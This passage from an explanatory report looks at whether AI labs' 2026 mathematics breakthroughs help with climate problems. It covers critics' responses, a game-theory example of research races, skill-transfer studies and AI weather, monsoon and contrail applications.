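In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a Fields Medalist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. He begins with a story that supports the signatories. At about age 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but along the way he discovered a rule about repeated differences between powers, which later helped him understand polynomials better. He disagrees with the signatories about temperament. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and many fall somewhere in between. Gowers thinks the field has benefited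 from this mixture, and he worries that the declaration tells a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their attitude is wrong.

Gowers discloses that OpenAI gives him free and sometimes early access to its models, though it has never paid him. He also has grounds for resentment, because his group at Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models have removed one of the main reasons for that work.

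Two other critics were less gentle in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, compares famous problems to measuring longitude, which once took enormous effort. A satellite receiver now does it, and nobody mourns the lost skill. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, answers the complaint that companies have different goals from mathematicians with "Well, of course". He finds it strange that mathematicians spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published and now blame machines for being good at producing papers.

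The computational biologist Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, also doubts that the profession has nurtured its students and ideas with the care that the signatories describe. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, concludes that mathematicians should focus on how they hire, publish and train, because they control those things and not trillion-dollar companies. Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, suggests in *If math is more than proof* that explanations showing why somebody would think of an idea should earn academic credit comparable to what proofs of open problems used to earn.

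Complaining to the companies had some effect. OpenAI's response to the declaration led to an unpaid advisory group of nine mathematicians. One member who signed the declaration, Hairer (2026), insists in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the group is independent of the labs and aims to represent mathematicians' interests.

Nothing in the declaration or these replies calls for the labs to work on climate change. OpenAI could satisfy the signatories by avoiding famous problems and using the compute for advertising software. Anyone who wants labs to work on urgent problems has to argue for that separately.

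### What academics gain from their choices

Doğan's complaint about counting papers also applies to AI researchers in universities, and it is an old one. In *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), Kiri Wagstaff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined the papers from the previous year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 148 that included experiments, 37% used a public archive of standard datasets, and only about 1% discussed what the results meant for the field the data came from. A researcher could report better accuracy at classifying mushrooms without asking whether it was good enough to decide which ones were safe to eat. Wagstaff proposed goals that no benchmark score could satisfy, such as saving $100 million through better decisions or saving a life through a diagnosis recommended by a machine.

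Thirteen years later, researchers still felt the same pressure. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2026), Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues held interviews in 2025 with 26 people who build AI systems for poor or neglected communities, usually with a charity, hospital or public agency. The interviews covered 33 projects. The team added five of its own and sorted the obstacles into themes.

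Pressure to publish was one of the main obstacles. One participant said that a doctoral student's peers "can publish like 3 papers a year", while a student who tries to get a system into use may do engineering for months "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper". Another used to "smuggle" field work into papers about new methods, and spent a lot of effort on technical improvements that were not really useful. One of the study's authors had added trivial theorems to satisfy traditional reviewers. The study cites an earlier finding that 72% of such projects never leave research and development, although publishing pressure is only one reason.

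The reviewers have a point. The purpose of research is to discover new things, and a student who spends a year connecting software to a hospital's database may learn little about research. As one participant put it, "PhD students are here to solve research problems." Universities could hire engineers to do the other work, but they would need to find the money.

The study is better evidence of how researchers experience the obstacles than of how much useful work those obstacles prevent. Most participants worked at universities in rich countries, and Majumdar and colleagues found them through their published papers, so the sample misses people who gave up before publishing. The study's definition of social impact also covers only part of climate work, since it would include flood warnings for subsistence farmers but probably not a better battery.

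AI may be changing which questions scientists choose. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But the AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people to established questions with plenty of data.

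AI probably doesn't account for all of the threefold difference in output, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may also adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing is small, and it was measured by how widely papers spread across a computer-generated map of topics. It still matters for the climate if the explanation is right. Weather forecasting, which has decades of daily records, would attract more scientists, while topics with sparse measurements, such as the carbon content of African soils, would attract fewer. Each scientist gains by moving to a well-measured topic, so nobody has much reason to stay with a poorly measured one.

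### How a race can favour the less valuable problem

Economists use the term "direction of innovation" for which problems people research, as distinct from how much research they do. Much of their work concerns competition, which can lead firms to projects they would not have chosen on their own.

Suppose that two labs each have enough staff and compute for one project. Each can either prove a famous conjecture in one year or develop a cheap material for capturing carbon dioxide in two. Each year of work costs a lab $10 million. Whichever lab first announces a breakthrough of either kind gains $100 million from impressed investors. The conjecture earns nothing more, but the first lab to develop the material also makes $40 million from sales. If both labs choose the same project, each has an even chance of finishing first.

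A lab without a rival would choose the material. It would make 100 + 40 − 20 = $120 million, against 100 − 10 = $90 million for the conjecture. With a rival, lab A's expected profit, in millions of dollars, depends on what lab B does:

| Lab A chooses | Lab B chooses the conjecture | Lab B chooses the material |
|---|---|---|
| The conjecture | 50 − 10 = 40 | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| The material | 40 − 20 = 20 | 70 − 20 = 50 |

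Lab A does better with the conjecture whatever lab B chooses, and the same is true for lab B. So both choose the conjecture and expect $40 million each, although they would expect $50 million each if both worked on the material.

Now suppose the proof is worth $10 million to the world and the material $200 million. The labs spend $20 million between them and produce something worth $10 million. If they had divided the work, they would have spent $30 million and produced $210 million in value. The $100 million from investors isn't a benefit to the world, because the competition only determines which lab gets it.

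The result depends on how much that first headline is worth. If it brought in between $20 million and $60 million, one lab would leave the conjecture to the other and develop the material. Below $20 million, both would work on the material. The labs would also divide the work if the developer's sales rose from $40 million to between $60 million and $120 million. The example exaggerates by giving investors' money only to the first lab, when several labs attracted attention in 2026. But it shows that both labs can end up working on a puzzle even if neither prefers puzzles.

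The example contains two distortions that Bryan and Lemus analyse in *The Direction of Innovation* (2017). Competing firms race towards easy projects, and they fail to capture the full value of their inventions, as when a lab earns $40 million from a material worth $200 million. Bryan and Lemus show that ordinary patents and prizes do not reliably correct firms' choice of projects. The right reward for an invention depends on the value of the inventions that firms pass over to pursue it, which a patent office cannot observe.

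In *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), Hopenhayn and Squintani describe a different fault. In their model, too many researchers crowd into the areas with the highest returns and solve the good problems too soon. Each firm that joins a popular area ignores that it leaves less for the others. Firms keep joining until the area pays no better than the least valuable problem that anyone still solves, which wipes out the whole advantage of having better problems available. The model fits Tao's account of what a rumour can do to a promising problem, but it doesn't predict a preference for puzzles. If carbon capture became the most profitable field, firms would crowd into that instead.

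The best evidence that firms favour quick results comes from medicine. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Budish, Roin and Williams studied clinical trials of cancer drugs. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, which takes less time when the patients are close to death. One trial of a treatment for advanced prostate cancer took three years, while a trial for an early stage of the disease took 18. Companies normally file for a patent before trials begin, so a long trial also leaves them fewer years of protected sales. Budish and colleagues found that companies invested much less where patients had longer to live, and at the time no drug had ever been approved in the United States for preventing lung cancer.

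Two comparisons suggest that the bias towards short trials isn't fully explained by early cancers being harder to treat or by doctors putting the sickest patients first. The bias was weaker in publicly funded trials and in trials for blood cancers, where regulators accept earlier signs of success, such as the disappearance of cancer cells from the blood, instead of making companies wait for survival data. Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays. In blood cancers, companies seem to have pursued treatments for patients they would otherwise have neglected because they could show results sooner, without anybody offering them a larger reward.

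## Does skill at mathematics carry over to climate problems?

Some skill at mathematics carries over to climate problems, mainly on tasks where people can check the result soon afterwards. The theorems AI proves have so far hardly helped with the climate, but the ability behind them can be more useful than the theorems themselves. Google DeepMind, for example, has used one system both to work on open problems in mathematics and to save computing power in Google's data centres.

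### What the Navier-Stokes proof means in practice

Climate models calculate the movement of air and seawater with versions of the Navier-Stokes equations, but Schneider explains why a proof that these equations can break down has little bearing on climate projections.

In ordinary turbulence, large eddies break up into smaller ones until viscosity turns their energy into heat. This happens at the Kolmogorov scale, which is around a millimetre in the lower atmosphere. A cubic millimetre of air holds about 25 quadrillion molecules, so scientists can treat air as a continuous substance at every size that turbulence reaches. In a blow-up, the energy gathers in a space so small that the equations no longer hold, because they leave out compression and the motion of individual molecules. A forecaster therefore learns nothing about the wind from an infinite speed in the equations, whether or not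 they include an external force.

Climate modellers struggle with motions at much larger scales. In slides on the Krell Institute website, Schneider puts the scale of cloud motions at about 10 to 100 metres, while a global model divides the atmosphere into squares 10 to 50 kilometres wide. The model can't calculate what happens inside a cloud, so modellers approximate it with simplified formulas. A theorem about vortices that shrink without limit does not improve those formulas.

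Kovac put the question to engineers in the Scientific American article *What does OpenAI’s blockbuster mathematics proof mean for the real world?* Justin Beroz, who runs a company that specialises in turbulence, said the proof's effect on engineering was "not much". Florian Schaefer of New York University said engineers already treat the equations as an approximation and care only whether it is good enough where they use it. Spencer Bryngelson of Georgia Tech, however, thinks the proof could have useful knock-on effects, though nobody can yet say how.

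Beroz also described a problem that engineers want to solve. A new airplane can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and about half of that money goes on building physical prototypes and testing them in wind tunnels, because "the software sucks". Simulations that cut this spending by a tenth would save $1.5 billion per airplane, about a hundred times the highest estimate of what OpenAI's run cost. The proof doesn't provide such simulations, but he thinks it might eventually contribute to better ones.

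### Faster matrices and Fourier transforms

Some other results from 2026 look more practical because they concern calculations that computers do constantly. Training a neural network, for example, consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The method students learn takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81. OpenAI proved in October 2026 that n^2.25 is enough, and in November that no method can do better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, calls the November result the bigger shock. He had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, one of the most famous conjectures in his field.

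The formulas n³ and n^2.25 leave out a constant multiplier. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, a thousandfold difference. But if each of the new method's billion steps stands for a thousand or more ordinary operations, the new method saves nothing at this size. The earlier methods with the lowest exponents had such large multipliers that nobody used them.

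The Fourier transform splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. Climate scientists use it, and ACE, an AI model of the atmosphere, is built around a version of it. The standard method takes about n log n operations for n data points. OpenAI's October method replaces log n with log n to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's", according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). For a billion data points, that saves roughly one operation in three trillion. Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims…* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved a far better result in November, that the true figure in the standard model of such calculations is about n times the square root of log n. For a billion points, that would mean about a fifth as many operations if the constant multipliers were equal. But ACE has only about 360 points around each circle of latitude, and at that size the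 multipliers matter more than the formula.

Before the November results, Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for anything in OpenAI's October release. He thinks critics who harp on this misunderstand how mathematical progress "eventually pulls the rest of science and technology and human civilization with it". If mathematicians understood the clever ideas in all 372 papers, he argues, they would do many new things with them, some of them practical. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász similarly says that people developed large parts of mathematics because they found it beautiful, and that many of the results later proved useful.

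History supports them, although people tend to remember the theorems that found a use and forget the rest. Aaronson's argument also depends on somebody understanding the proofs, and that work had barely begun when he wrote. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, needed AI help to read OpenAI's paper on the problem she had worked on for years. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that usefulness can't be separated from understanding, because people who lack it don't know which answers they need. Aaronson allows that AI models might also take over understanding and applying the ideas.

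Delay is a more serious problem with counting these benefits towards the climate. Lebovici's target requires cutting global emissions by at least half before 2050. A theorem first used in 2060 may be extremely valuable, but it will come too late to help meet that target.

### Does training in mathematics improve other skills?

In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Bubeck values mathematics for the reasoning ability it builds in a model rather than for the theorems. He compares the model to a student who learns mathematics to think logically and will probably never write proofs for a living. He also says that OpenAI's training methods are general, so progress in other sciences should follow.

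The training methods could work in many fields even if skill at mathematics doesn't carry over to them. A lab could use the same methods to train a model on chemistry if it had a way to score the attempts, but practice at mathematics is a shortcut to useful work only if the skill transfers.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 publicly available models that did well at mathematics, and found that most had failed to carry their gains over to other subjects. To find out why, they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems alone. Some copies learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and another was trained by reinforcement learning, with the method that DeepSeek used. The table gives the percentage of questions each got right. For imitation, it shows only the copy that became better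 at mathematics.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

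The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every measure. The copy trained by imitation got worse at programming and medicine, and lost more than half its score on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Huan and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts and so changes it less. They found that reinforcement learning mostly made logical words such as "But" and "So" more likely, while imitation made many words unrelated to the task more likely.

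Practice at mathematics can improve other skills, but the gains were uneven. Planning accounts for about two thirds of the improvement on the four other reasoning tests. Both kinds of training raised the planning score by more than 50 points from a very low start, which suggests that the untrained model scored low partly because it did not give its answers in the required form. In medicine, the model trained with reinforcement learning gained 2.6 points, a tenth of its gain in mathematics.

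The model in this experiment was tiny compared with the systems that proved theorems in 2026, and larger models may transfer more of their skill. The tests consisted of text questions with known answers, so a model could do well on all of them and still be unable to propose a working catalyst.

### One system for mathematics and engineering

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is better evidence for Bubeck's claim about general methods. A user gives it a problem description, a simple starting program and an automatic evaluator that scores programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, has a language model alter some of the better ones, scores the new versions with the evaluator and repeats the cycle. In mathematics, the language model often designs a search method, which an ordinary computer can then run on a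 large scale at low cost.

DeepMind has used the same procedure on Google's own computers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, AlphaEvolve found a simple formula for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The formula rates how well each machine suits a job, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reports that AlphaEvolve also helped improve the design of Google's next AI chips.

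Computers multiply large matrices in blocks, and AlphaEvolve also found a better way to choose the blocks for a routine that Google uses to train its Gemini models. This made the routine 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. The routine had therefore taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. The gain is modest and doesn't change the exponent, but it saved computing time immediately, which the proof about n^2.25 has not yet done.

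The application closest to climate work is AC optimal power flow, a calculation of how a power grid can meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading a line or letting the voltage drift too far. Exact methods are slow because the physics of alternating current is complicated, so engineers also train neural networks to propose solutions quickly. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve raised the rate at which one such network found feasible solutions from 14% to over 88%.

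That is a large improvement, but a feasible solution is only one that breaks none of the rules, and it may not be the cheapest. Up to 12% of the network's answers still broke a rule, so a control room would need a backup method. The task also doesn't require an AI that can do mathematics research. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes a network built specifically for grid calculations. It is orders of magnitude faster than conventional methods for alternating current, and more accurate than the simplified calculations that utilities use when short of time.

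Each AlphaEvolve result came from a new search with its own evaluator, so practising on geometry did not make it better at power grids. People had to set up each search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts spent many months rewriting problems before AlphaEvolve could find valid solutions. Even a request that would be clear to a mathematician, such as a better lower bound for how many spheres can touch a central one in 24 dimensions, often didn't suit the system. Redirecting AlphaEvolve to a climate problem would take similar work from people who know the problem well, and they would need a way to score the answers.

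Programming skill has carried over with less preparation. Most climate models are written in Fortran, an old programming language, and modernising one by hand can take years and cost millions of dollars. In *AI and climate modeling update* (2026), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt reports that a team used AI agents to quickly translate a complete ocean model into a modern system that runs on AI chips, without compromising the physics. Programmers can check a translation by running the old and new versions on the same case, which makes the task close to those labs train their models on.

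### Schneider on checking and trust

An evaluator can score a grid program almost at once but must wait until 2070 to score a projection for that year. Schneider thinks this difference should decide how scientists use AI. He borrows two terms from ancient philosophy, episteme for explanatory understanding and techne for the craft of predicting and making things.

When people can easily check predictions, practical skill (techne) can be enough without theoretical understanding (episteme). Anyone can compare a weather forecast with the next day's weather, so people can come to trust a model with a good record even if it gives no reasons for its output. AlphaFold doesn't explain its protein structures either, but biologists can compare them with structures from experiments, and they now use AlphaFold to study how drugs bind to their targets.

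Sometimes, though, people have to act on a prediction before they can check it. A city that builds storm drains today has to size them for rainfall decades from now, and an aircraft maker can't flight-test a wing until it has built one. Schneider argues that trust must then come from an "auditable causal chain" from the assumptions and data to the prediction. Scientists know the limits within which each link is valid, and they can test each link separately before they can test the prediction itself. In a climate model, the links include the equations for air flow and the numerical methods that solve them, which rest on established mathematical theory. *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI*, a paper on what AI researchers can learn from climate modelling, likewise says that physics-based models have gained trust partly because scientists can sometimes trace an error to a particular component.

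By this standard, a city should not size its drains using projections from a black box trained only on past weather. Scientists may still use black boxes to forecast tomorrow's weather. They may also put AI inside a climate model, as long as they can test its contribution and physical laws limit the errors it can cause.

*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026), a review that Schneider co-wrote, describes how his group, the Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA), does this. CliMA's model keeps the physical equations for large-scale air flow and radiation, and it enforces the conservation of mass and energy. AI models fill in smaller processes that are hard to derive from basic physics, such as the mixing between a cloud and the air around it. CliMA often trains these parts first on detailed simulations of small areas, then adjusts them until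 the statistics of the global model match satellite observations. It runs many versions of the model to find the settings that fit, and the spread among those settings gives a range of uncertainty for the projection.

CliMA keeps radiation separate because carbon dioxide affects clouds both by warming the planet and by directly changing how much heat radiation reaches them. Temperature and carbon dioxide have risen together throughout the historical record, so a model trained on that record alone might not be able to distinguish the two effects. It could then make badly wrong predictions about a scheme to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which would lower the temperature but leave the carbon dioxide in the air.

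CliMA gives AI a larger role in modeling snow. Today's snow varies so much with latitude and altitude that training data from present-day measurements probably covers most of the conditions a warmer world will bring. CliMA still requires the model to conserve water and energy.

Experiments with ACE, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), show that Schneider's worry is realistic. ACE is an emulator, an AI model that imitates a slower physics-based one. Researchers trained one version on simulated climates that had settled at today's level of carbon dioxide, double that level and four times that level. It reproduced a climate with triple the carbon dioxide well, since that lay between its training cases. But when researchers suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, the emulator's atmosphere adjusted fully within about 90 days, far ahead of the ocean model connected to it, and violated conservation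 of energy.

The developers then trained a new version on extra simulations in which carbon dioxide and ocean temperature varied independently. The new version separated the two effects better, despite training on about 25% fewer examples. So a black box can learn to handle conditions that have never occurred, provided a physics-based model supplies the examples. Scientists can also check an emulator against the model it copies, which Schmidt considers a large part of why emulators have succeeded. But this check only shows whether the copy is accurate, so if the original model is wrong about clouds, an accurate emulator will be wrong about them too.

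The original climate model may well be wrong. According to Slashdot's summary of Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026), clouds account for more than half of the variation between climate predictions. Beucler and colleagues concede that nobody can verify physics-based models against future climates either. If scientists can check each step, they can find an error, but they may not find it before a city builds its drains.

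Schneider and Chris Bretherton of Ai2 both helped write the October review, although Slashdot's summary presents them as rivals who disagree sharply about method. In November, Ai2 announced that it was working with Google on NeuralGCM+, a model that combines physics and AI to simulate the atmosphere and ocean together. Ai2 is now also developing the kind of hybrid that Schneider favours.

AI can also produce formulas that people can read. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* (2025) describes a program that searched detailed simulations for a formula that predicts cloud cover. The researchers put the formula into ICON, a global atmospheric model, and tuned the model against observations. Its errors in cloud cover fell by 75% over the Southern Ocean, and it remained stable when they warmed the surface by 4°C. The program was not a language model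 and had no training in proofs, but an AI that is good at mathematics could plausibly help find and simplify such formulas. Lean could confirm that a formula follows from its assumptions, but scientists would still need satellite data to check whether it describes real clouds.

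## What has AI achieved on climate problems so far?

AI has improved weather forecasts that millions of people already use, and in trials it has helped airlines avoid making some heat-trapping contrails. It has also produced drilling targets for geothermal energy, lists of new compounds for materials research, and better-controlled fusion experiments, but this work has hardly cut emissions so far. Each of these results came mainly from machine-learning models built for one task, with little contribution from the general AI models that proved theorems in 2026.

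### Weather forecasts in daily use

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an organisation of 35 countries, relies partly on AI for its forecasts. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) became fully operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). A conventional forecast, like a climate model, calculates the movement of air and moisture from physical equations on a grid. AIFS instead learned to forecast mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Given the current state of the atmosphere, AIFS predicts the state a few hours later, then repeats the process from its own prediction to forecast further ahead.

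In July 2025, ECMWF (2025) added an ensemble version, which makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. Both versions run alongside the physics-based model. A 2026 update added wave forecasts and ECMWF's first data-driven forecasts of snow cover.

According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS makes errors 5 to 15% smaller than the physics-based model for most variables, in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. It can forecast rain up to a day further ahead with similar accuracy, so its five-day forecast can be about as good as the physics-based model's four-day forecast. AIFS is also much better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones, but it tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid cells are 31 km wide, compared with 9 km in the physics-based model, so it misses local detail. The ensemble version improves some scores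 by up to 25%, though ECMWF found that high in the atmosphere it does worse than the physics-based ensemble.

Soon after AIFS went into service, it began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system. In slides, ECMWF (2026) calls this "rain pox" and traces it to an update of the physics-based model that supplies AIFS with its starting conditions. The update changed the soil moisture values, which triggered the false rain because AIFS had learned a false connection between wet soil and rain. ECMWF corrected the soil data and retrained AIFS with less weight on soil moisture, which also slightly improved its other scores.

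Rain pox is the kind of error Schneider fears from black boxes, but he accepts them in weather forecasting because people can spot such errors within days, when the predicted rain doesn't come. It also shows how much AIFS still depends on the older physics-based model, which helped make its training data and prepares the starting point for every forecast.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

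In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers by text message. A farmer who plants at the first rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows, so the forecasters had to predict the first wet spell that would not soon be followed by a long dry one. A forecast has to come weeks ahead to affect what a farmer sows, and it has to be local because the monsoon's arrival in southern India is a poor predictor of when it will reach the rest of the country.

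Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, argue that a forecast should beat what farmers would have worked out for themselves. Forecasters often compare their models with the historical record, which gives the same dates all season. A farmer can do better by noticing that the rains have not come yet. The researchers built this knowledge into a statistical model with a standard rule of probability:

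P(rains start next week, given no start yet) = P(rains start next week) / P(no start yet)

For one region at about 18°N, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by then, the statistical model puts the chance of a start that week at 42%. Together, these figures imply that the rains had not started by that date in about 21% of years (0.09 / 0.42 ≈ 0.21).

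The AI models alone did not reliably beat this simple calculation at longer lead times. They also could not predict the dry-spell condition directly, because forecasting the monsoon's start 30 days ahead would require a 60-day rainfall forecast. So the researchers combined the statistical model with two AI models, AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, and weighted each according to how far ahead the forecast was. The AI predictions count for a lot one week ahead but for less than the historical record at four weeks.

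They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the rains started and 0 if they did not. Lower scores are better. If the rains arrive in the week after 26 June, a 42% forecast scores (1 − 0.42)² = 0.34 and a 9% forecast scores 0.83. Over the years 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast beat the statistical model by roughly 15% at one week ahead. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted out to four weeks, compared with three weeks in tests on 1965 to 1978.

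The 2025 season was a good test because the monsoon reached southern India early, advanced for about a week and then stalled for almost three. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, most people expected an early season everywhere, but the forecast predicted the pause. Aitken and colleagues report that the forecast's Brier score that year was about 20% better than the historical record's. This somewhat overstates the forecast's skill, because the historical record is a poor guide in an unusual year.

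The project needed many people besides the modellers. The ministry already had a system for texting farmers, the state of Odisha reached nearly a million more by voice message, and a charity called Precision Development tested the wording with farmers. In May 2026 the government launched its own version, which covers 3,196 districts known as blocks and issues forecasts every Wednesday. Rediff (2026) reports that a minister put its margin of error at around four days. Monsoon forecasting is therefore now in routine use, and the OpenAI Foundation is paying to extend such forecasts to other countries.

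It is less clear whether the messages made farmers better off. The best evidence comes from an earlier randomised trial in 250 villages in the state of Telangana, which used a forecast from Germany's Potsdam Institute rather than the 2025 AI system. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they expected planted 22% less land, while those who learned it would come earlier planted 21% more. Households that received the forecast also spent 7% more on food per person than those in the comparison villages. Severe flooding that year made the effect on profits unclear. A University of Chicago page mentions a study in which early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes, but J-PAL's summary of the Telangana trial reports no effect that large.

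Aitken and colleagues think profit is the wrong measure and would rather ask whether farmers changed their decisions. A cautious farmer warned of a possible drought may buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less, and be better off for the protection even if the drought doesn't come. Their measure is reasonable if farmers understand the forecast and its probabilities are accurate, but a government choosing between forecasts and irrigation will still want to know how each affects incomes. The University of Chicago planned to survey how many recipients read the 2025 messages and acted on them.

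### Climate models for the next fifty years

AI has been less successful at making projections for the coming decades. In November 2026, Ai2 announced NeuralGCM+, a hybrid model planned as the successor to one of the two AI models used in the monsoon forecast. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million over three years, plus $1.8 million in cloud computing credits (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google…*). That is about what the compute for the Navier-Stokes proof would have cost at public prices.

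Like CliMA's model, NeuralGCM keeps the physical equations for large-scale air flow. It uses machine learning only for smaller-scale processes such as clouds and rainfall, one vertical column of the atmosphere at a time. Ai2's own emulator, ACE, has to learn how the whole atmosphere changes. A single column is easier to learn, and Ai2 hopes that what the model learns about columns will hold better as the planet warms. In a public benchmark, the existing atmosphere-only version of NeuralGCM simulated a year of global weather in eight minutes on one of Google's AI chips. Simulations this fast let researchers explore many more possible futures.

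Ai2 plans to add an ocean and sea ice, then test whether the model reproduces the regional temperatures and rainfall of the past 50 years more accurately than conventional models. It will also test the model on warmer climates absent from its training data. Because nobody has observed those climates, Ai2 will have to compare the results with conventional simulations. NeuralGCM+ is at the simulation stage, and Ai2 says reliable projections of the future remain a central research task.

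Rasmus Benestad (2026) described a difficulty with using AI for downscaling in *AI/ML climate magic?*, a January post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. Downscaling converts a global model's coarse output into local detail, such as rainfall in one valley. An AI model can learn from past weather how the valley responds to conditions over a whole region. Benestad thinks the biggest problem is that this past data does not represent a warmer climate, and he fears that administrators will replace older statistical methods with AI because it is cheaper. Ai2 agrees that models trained only on historical data struggle with climates nobody has experienced yet.

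One reader objected in a comment on the post that every downscaling method has this problem. This is largely true, because the statistical methods that Benestad prefers also take their relationships from past data. But a simple statistical formula is easier to inspect, and a scientist can ask whether it has a physical reason to hold at higher temperatures. The same reader pointed out a more cautious use of AI at NASA, where researchers trained a fast imitation of a climate model to find better settings for the real model, which still uses physical equations to produce the projections.

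### Flying around contrails

Aircraft can already use AI to reduce their effect on the climate, without new engines or fuel. When a plane flies through cold, humid air, ice crystals form around the soot in its exhaust and leave a white trail called a contrail. Most contrails vanish quickly, but some spread into thin clouds that trap heat for hours. McDermott (2026), in *Google and the UK think changing flights paths could cut down on climate change*, cites an estimate by the nonprofit Contrails.org that contrails cause 1 to 2% of global warming. A small minority of flights causes most of the warming from contrails, and these flights can often avoid the air that produces it by changing altitude.

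*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial on American Airlines flights from the United States to Europe between January and May 2025. Google trained a narrow model on satellite images of contrails, matched with the weather at the time. The model uses ECMWF weather forecasts to predict the probability that a visible contrail will form in a given place. The researchers multiplied that probability by the average warming of contrails at the same latitude, season and time of day. Time of day matters because contrails at night trap heat, while those in daytime also reflect sunlight and may cool the planet slightly. Most of the flights in the trial were at night.

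Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each pair of cities to the treatment or control group. They counted only flights whose normal route was likely to cause warming equivalent to at least 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For flights in the treatment group, the airline's planning software drew up an alternative route, counting contrails as a cost of $50 a tonne alongside fuel and delays. The dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground and shares responsibility for it with the pilots, could choose either route. After the trial ended, another program matched contrails in satellite images to individual flights.

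| Flights compared with the control group | Number | Reduction in contrail length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible treatment flights | 1,232 | 11.6% | 2.1% to 20.3% |
| Dispatcher released the alternative plan | 190 | 29.5% | 9.7% to 46.0% |
| Crew also flew it as planned | 112 | 62.0% | 47.1% to 75.3% |

The AI forecast evidently worked, but people seldom used it. Dispatchers said they had less time for contrails when they were busy, and they disliked plans that made the aircraft climb or descend mid-flight. They also had no side view of the air to avoid, so some changes made no sense to them. Near the organised tracks across the Atlantic, the software lacked its usual tools for contrail plans, and many dispatchers gave up.

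The 11.6% figure probably overstates the effect of the plans that dispatchers released. They released plans for 15.4% of the flights, and contrails on those flights fell by 29.5%, which accounts for a reduction of only about 4.5% across the whole group. The rest must have come from flights that took no special action, so it probably reflects chance or differences between the routes. The confidence interval easily includes 4.5%.

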